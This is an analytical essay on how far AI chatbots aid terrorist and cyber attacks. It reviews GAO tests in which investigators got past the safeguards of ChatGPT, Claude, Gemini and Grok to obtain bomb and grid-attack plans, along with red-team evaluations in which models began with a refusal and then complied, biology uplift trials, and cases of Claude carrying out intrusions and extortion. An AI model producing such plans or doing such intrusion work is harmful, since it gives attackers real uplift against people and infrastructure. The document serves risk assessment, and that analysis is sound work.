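In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, two for vehicle bombs meant to cause mass casualties and two for attacks on the electricity grid. Every system's safeguards reacted, but GAO's staff got past them and obtained each plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

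GAO found that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. Saving time lowers the risk of discovery. For the lone plotter in the earlier example, who needs a year and has a 5 percent chance per month of being discovered, cutting two months of research to a day would raise the chance of staying hidden from 54 to 60 percent. The gain is modest because buying materials and building the weapon would take as long as before.

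GAO tested what chatbots would write, but nobody tried to carry out the plans, and there was no comparison group of people working with a search engine. The record of American bomb plots suggests how much plotters could gain from better plans. The authorities foiled most of the plots that Benda and Doctor collected, and only 9 percent failed for other reasons. If AI had fixed all of those failures and changed nothing else, the success rate would have risen from 11 to 20 percent. AI would have a larger effect only if it helped plotters avoid the police or persuaded more people to try.

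Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit in London, has tested many more models. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) describes a pilot that put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. About a third of the answers gave help beyond what an attacker could easily find on the web. The models refused 57 percent of requests outright, and for another 15 percent they began with a refusal but then gave the content anyway. Two openly available models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

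The pilot asked each question only once, in English, with no follow-up, so persistent users would probably get more help. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the results, an automated system ran equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, and the testers graded how much each answer added to that. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information.

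This is a better test than counting refusals. But each model received about 90 requests, only some of them about such weapons, so "at least one" could mean that a model rarely did this. The test also only compares two pieces of text, so it doesn't measure whether a beginner could tell a correct answer from a confident mistake, get the materials or do the work safely.

In October, Tech Against Terrorism reported on more than 130 models, three in five of which failed its safety test. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. That standard is sensible because one bad answer could matter, but the failure rate does not mean that three in five models give dangerous answers most of the time.

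Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person could find most of the information anyway. He told DW that he worries more about a chatbot's ability to coach someone through conversation, which a manual cannot do. A chatbot can answer questions when something goes wrong. The best way to find out how much that helps is to watch novices try.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky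 biology questions.

The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks were modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions beyond safety training. To succeed, they had to complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

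Four of the 77 people with AI managed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

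Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Its results are consistent with AI cutting the chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Small gains can also compound over several steps. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done only on paper or a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to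 30 minutes per question.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Eight weeks in a laboratory | Questions and programming tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 95% range for the ratio | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Age of the models | Mid-2025 | Mostly first half of 2025 |

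The computer-based study also has weaknesses. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random, and everyone knew which condition they were in. AI working alone often beat the novices who used it, so much of their improvement may have come from copying its answers. Copying answers would still help an attacker who needed an answer, but not one who had to learn a practical skill.

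The gap between the two results suggests that tacit knowledge is an important bottleneck. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. But wrong information was also a problem, in addition to missing practical skill. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, which better models could correct.

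The models in both studies are well over a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Anthropic's trials of Claude models from 2025 found notable gains in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that such company trials have been very small, some with only eight to ten participants. A laboratory trial as large as Hong's, using models from late 2026, would be far more informative about the present risk than either study.

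### Cyberattacks

Hacking is different because AI can do much of the work itself. No one has to grow cells or handle explosives, so a system that can break into a network gives its user that ability directly.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, far less than a professional tester would charge for a day's work. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

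The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal using the public version would face safeguards, and a company with a good security team might notice the intrusion. Even so, progress has been fast. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network until April.

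Criminals could avoid a company's monitoring by using models that anyone can download, but these have been less capable. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released for download in July 2026. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American systems reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit software flaws.

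Hackers have already used AI to break into computer systems. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Claude helped with the break-ins and with setting the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. That November the company reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty targets. Claude did most of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

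These are stronger cases of uplift than most of the terrorist plots, because the AI carried out steps that would otherwise have taken skilled people many hours. But both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used, and neither shows how many attacks the same people could have managed without it. Ransom payments show no obvious effect from AI. They peaked in 2023 and were lower in 2024 and 2025, though victims may have become less willing to pay. The test results from late 2026 are too recent to be reflected in these figures.

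### Has AI contributed to a mass-casualty attack?

At least two of the attacks in the table killed ten or more people. In New Orleans, the attacker scouted the area with smart glasses before driving a truck into a crowd. He could have filmed the same streets with an ordinary phone, and he killed his victims with the truck, so there is little reason to attribute any of the deaths to AI.

The Delhi explosion is a more serious candidate. Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, and if the answers helped the cell build the bomb, AI contributed to a mass-casualty attack. But nobody has shown that the attack would have failed or killed fewer people without ChatGPT. Indian investigators described a network that included several doctors, and police had seized nearly three tonnes of explosive material from it shortly before the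 blast. People with that much education, material and organisation could plausibly have built a bomb using other sources of information.

Tumbler Ridge raises the different issue of missed warnings. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the shooting but did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The family of a badly injured girl is suing the company over that decision. Chatbot conversations could give the police a warning that they would not get when someone reads a bomb manual at home.

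Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", linked to more than 70 deaths. That total includes everyone who died in a linked attack, however little the AI contributed, so it is not a count of the people AI has killed. If the tracker includes the attacks in New Orleans, Delhi and Tumbler Ridge, those three account for about half of the deaths. By comparison, the Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2025 alone.

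*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, concludes that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient, but finds limited evidence that it has significantly increased operational capability. Juelich's interviews, published two months later, weaken that conclusion somewhat, at least for organised groups. But she also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as yet to happen.

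A moderate effect from AI could easily have gone unnoticed, because court cases describe what suspects did months or years earlier, and there are few cases. If 16 bomb plots a year reach the American courts and 11 percent succeed, about two succeed in a typical year. Doubling the success rate would raise that to three or four. But at the original rate, four or more would succeed by chance in about one year in ten, so it could take several years of data to distinguish even a doubling from bad luck.

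## Do these precedents carry over to AI?

Chatbots have been public for only four years, which is too short to learn much about their long-run effect from attack records. Forecasters therefore rely largely on older technologies, and optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about which of those technologies AI resembles.

### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting little change has three premises:

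1. Ordinary people have long been able to get the means to kill many others.
2. Very few of them have done so.
3. AI mostly repackages information that people could already find.

If all three are true, cheap AI should barely change the rate of mass-casualty attacks.

Some terrorism researchers expect attackers to use AI mostly as a faster search engine and translator. They point out that terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but slower to adopt new weapons. When terrorists do innovate, they usually adapt something cheap and familiar. The IRA, for example, timed many of its bombs with a pocket device sold to remind motorists about their parking meters.

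Earlier alarms were also premature. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that terrorist attacks could come from a few keystrokes, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. This is weak evidence about AI, however, if the terrorists of 2009 simply lacked hacking skills, which AI could supply. Exaggerating a threat can also do harm, as when the fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

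The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to misuse AI, but argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that society can cope much as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies. They doubt that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, because harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may look the same whether a marketer or a password thief wrote it. They therefore think the main defences should be "downstream" of the model, where an attacker tries to use its output, such as email filters, programmes for finding and fixing software flaws, and checks on people who order biological materials.

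This argument is convincing for phishing emails but less so for biology, where a request for help with a dangerous pathogen can reveal a lot about its purpose.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines the precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but Congress later passed a much narrower law. The government also gave up most of its controls on encryption, which became the basis of online banking and shopping.

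Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is software that searches other software for flaws. Such tools have outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, yet people came to use them mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, and that 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

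*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show that AI is like those technologies, and the similarity has to be checked feature by feature.

### What AI changes

The first two premises hold for weapons that kill dozens. Weapons that kill thousands have stayed scarce, so the low number of attacks with them is weak evidence about how people would use them if they were widely available.

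AI could also change the number of people who want to attack, because it may give some people a motive. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Days earlier, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Neither incident came close to a mass-casualty attack, but anger at new technology has led to long campaigns of violence before.

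Much of what chatbots have told would-be attackers so far has only repackaged available information. But when an attempt fails, a chatbot can ask what happened and suggest a correction, while someone using a manual has to work out the problem alone. This should help most when someone has materials and time but keeps making mistakes. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear increase in the number of novices who finished, but it used older models.

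AI might also replace some of an attacker's accomplices. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI might be able to do what used to take teams of experts. Aum Shinrikyo's secrecy cut it off from outside experts. AI would have given its leaders advice without their having to recruit or trust another person, but it would not have done the physical work at the sarin plant.

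Having fewer accomplices also makes a plot harder to discover. If AI could replace four of the five plotters in the earlier invented example, and the work still took a year, the plot would be about twelve times as likely to stay secret, even if the weapon were no better.

In cyberattacks, AI can do more of the attacker's work than any of the older technologies did. A bomb manual only gives instructions, whereas AI can carry out the attack itself. AI models have taken over a simulated company network without human help, although nobody was defending it.

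AI has also spread unusually fast. Two years after the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20 percent for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people used it only occasionally and that a computer cost far more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in its response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than on cautious institutions such as hospitals. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often before their hospitals had officially adopted it.

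The two sides disagree less about attacks than it seems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new tools, so their prediction that AI will change the economy slowly doesn't mean misuse will be slow. Internet access is still uneven, however. Chad and Mozambique both face serious terrorist threats, but in early 2025 only 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique were online.

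One AI system also covers many fields. Dynamite helped only those attackers who used bombs, but a new model may give better advice on explosives, chemistry, biology and hacking at the same time. Sealed medicine bottles and airport metal detectors each dealt with one method after attackers had used it. Defenders could find it much harder to deal with several new methods at once.

The AI Futures Project thinks these precedents will soon be of little use because AI will start to improve itself and become far more capable than it is today. Its article put this two to ten years away. If that happens, the record of today's chatbots could also become a poor guide to later systems.

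### What AI leaves in place

A chatbot cannot supply chemicals, a pathogen or enriched uranium. An attacker still has to buy, steal or make them, and suppliers can notice the attempt. AI can suggest substitutes or help with a convincing cover story, but a seller who checks customers can refuse the sale.

Chatbot use also leaves records. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter suspected of planning attacks on the Israeli embassy and a mosque. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* reports that police found no imminent plot, but did find ChatGPT logs with violent fantasies and questions about explosives. Reading a manual at home would have left much less evidence.

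This protection is weaker when people run a model on their own computers. No company can see the conversation, and users can remove the model's safety training. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters recommending such models for that reason. *AI security policy* argues that safeguards are modestly effective on models that companies host, but that sophisticated users can turn to open models. The history of encryption suggests that records will mostly help police catch careless plotters.

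Defenders also use AI. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes how banks already use it to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds and email providers use it to catch phishing. But even if AI improves attack and defense equally, the effects may not cancel out. *The dual use gap* points out that defensive AI helps only defenders who have access to it, staff who can use it, and enough time to respond. A large bank has all three, but a small hospital may have none.

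### Could ordinary attacks become more competent?

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that AI could make bombings and shootings deadlier without any new weapon. He says AI companies have concentrated on preventing attacks with weapons of mass destruction and done much less about ordinary ones. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. He also compares the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes the differences in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

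Only a few attackers would have to become more competent for this to matter. If one in ten attacks that now kill three people killed 168 instead, the average death toll would rise from three to about 20.

But the examples are poor evidence that information explains why some attacks were deadlier than others. The Oklahoma City bombers relied on army experience and printed books at a time when few people were online, yet their bomb was far deadlier than those of the Boston bombers, who had the modern internet and *Inspire*. The Oklahoma City bombers had much more explosive material and a truck to carry it. The San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, while the Paris attacks involved three teams and coordinators who had come from Syria. AI could help a couple improve their plan, but it could not provide more gunmen.

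Brobst's argument is stronger for armed groups. In one of the article's scenarios, militants in Africa capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, then use AI to translate its manual and a training video. Such a group already has fighters, weapons and somewhere to practise, so instruction may be what it lacks. Former Boko Haram members described using chatbots in a similar way.

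Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst scenarios worse but the likelier ones only moderately worse, though small gains can add up. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs show where AI might help attackers. The bombs became deadlier through years of trial and error, then deteriorated towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, when the group had lost many of its engineers. A chatbot could give replacements some of the lost technical knowledge, but it would be less useful for the tacit knowledge the engineers had gained through practice.

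They also expect chatbots to take over some of the work of the Islamic State's "virtual planners", members who guided attackers abroad over the internet. A human planner can handle only a limited number of recruits and risks exposing the group with every message. A chatbot has neither problem, though it cannot supply money, contacts or a trusted accomplice.

The example of drones suggests that we shouldn't assume terrorists will be slow to adopt new weapons. The terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross admitted that he and many other analysts had dismissed early concerns about terrorists using drones. They had imagined militants copying large American military drones, which American air power could easily shoot down, but the Islamic State adapted small commercial ones instead.

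### What if a weapon needed no scarce material?

The other worry is a single catastrophic attack. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

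His main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have closed physics departments and tried to confiscate the materials, but the secret would have come out eventually. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people would have done so.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He thinks today's world is vulnerable because states have a limited ability to prevent crimes and to solve global problems together, and because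 people's motives vary so much. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

A more destructive weapon can devastate civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines a bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Terrorists might destroy a few cities with it, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation, which he thinks would probably not last more than a few years.

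That timing depends on how many teams try and how many escape detection. If each plotter again has a 5 percent chance per month of revealing the plot, about one five-person team in 22 would stay hidden for a year. If teams tried as often as groups tried to get nuclear weapons in Bunn's count, and every undetected team succeeded, there would be one success every 55 to 110 years. Even that would be far too often for a weapon that could kill billions. One success every three years would take about seven teams a year. An easier weapon might attract that many, but we can't tell from the historical record.

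Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. This warning matters because Bostrom thinks general protection against such inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objects that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, because if it contains a black ball and people keep drawing, someone will eventually draw it. In reality, people can choose which technologies to develop first, including protective ones.

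*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) explains why the fact that nobody has yet found an easy way to cause mass destruction is only weak evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis. People searching by chance explore a tiny fraction of what is possible, while people who understand a subject can search in the right direction. Past terrorists rarely worked at the frontier of science, so they barely searched at all. AI could change that if it gave them a better understanding of where to look. But Nielsen also describes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely, and nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

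*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises a similar worry about AI and biology. It notes that Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo with "limited expertise" and argues that a similar group with AI could cause far greater devastation. Some models without biological safeguards already beat experts on virology tests, and a pathogen can spread long before anyone develops a treatment. The paper concludes that attackers have the advantage in biology, so governments should restrict access to models that could help build biological weapons.

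Aum is an awkward example for them because its biological programme failed even though it had a trained chemist, a large budget and years to work. High scores on virology tests also do not show that a novice could do the laboratory work. But their argument about contagion does not depend on Aum.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control advanced AI chips as they controlled uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, since its basic methods are public and freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months. Chips do limit who can train a new model, but copying a released model costs almost nothing, whereas each additional nuclear bomb requires more fissile material. Chip controls may therefore give defenders some time, but governments cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

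### Which bottlenecks does AI remove?

| Kind of attack | What has held most attackers back | What AI could make easier | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Materials, safe handling, avoiding discovery | Research and correcting mistakes | Bomb manuals |
| Chemical | Large-scale production and delivery | Technical planning | Aum's sarin programme |
| Biological, not contagious | Practical skill, materials and delivery | Planning and some troubleshooting | Aum's biological programme |
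| Biological, contagious | Practical skill and access to a pathogen | Planning and some troubleshooting | None |
| Nuclear | Fissile material | Design work | Published bomb principles |
| Cyber | Skill and labour | Most of the work | Ransomware, in part |

Bomb manuals are a good precedent for AI's effect on bombings because chatbots offer the same kind of help in a better form. American bombings fell while instructions became free and possible to get in private, so it would be surprising if AI alone caused a large rise in bombings. But manuals could not correct a reader's mistakes, and many home-made bombs fail or kill their makers. If chatbots corrected enough of those mistakes, attacks could become deadlier even if their number kept falling.

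AI may help more with chemical weapons than the small number of past attacks suggests. Danzig thought a trained chemist could learn much of the work from written instructions, and chatbots provide written advice. Aum made sarin in a laboratory but couldn't run its factory, a problem that better technical advice might have eased. It would still have needed the plant, the ingredients and a way to avoid the police. Even a successful attack would harm mainly the people exposed to the release, so this precedent gives some guidance on how much harm an attack could do, as well as how hard it would be to carry out.

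Practical skill is a bigger obstacle in biology. For toxins and diseases that do not spread between people, Aum's failures are still relevant, though AI could help a future group notice errors that Aum missed. For a contagious pathogen, the record gives some idea of how difficult the work is but almost no idea of how many people an attack could kill. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI, and they make sense even if Kapoor and Narayanan underestimate the risk.

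AI makes the least difference for nuclear weapons. Three young physicists produced a credible bomb design in the 1960s, and a terrorist with a perfect design would still need fissile material. The precedent would no longer hold if AI found a much easier way to make that material, but nobody has shown that such a way exists.

No single precedent fits cyberattacks. People can copy AI hacking tools, as they can encryption software, and the tools help defenders as well as attackers, as older flaw-finding programs did. But those programs still needed an expert to turn a flaw into an attack, and AI can now do much of that itself. Ransomware is the best guide to motives. Mass killings are rare mainly because most people will not kill strangers, but many more are willing to steal from them, so that reluctance offers little protection against cyberattacks.

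Software companies can fix a popular browser quickly, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and water systems may run software with known flaws for years, because operators cannot easily shut them down or the original developer has gone out of business. So even if defenders gain the advantage in protecting browsers, attackers may for a time have it in hospitals and waterworks, where a break-in is more likely to kill people.
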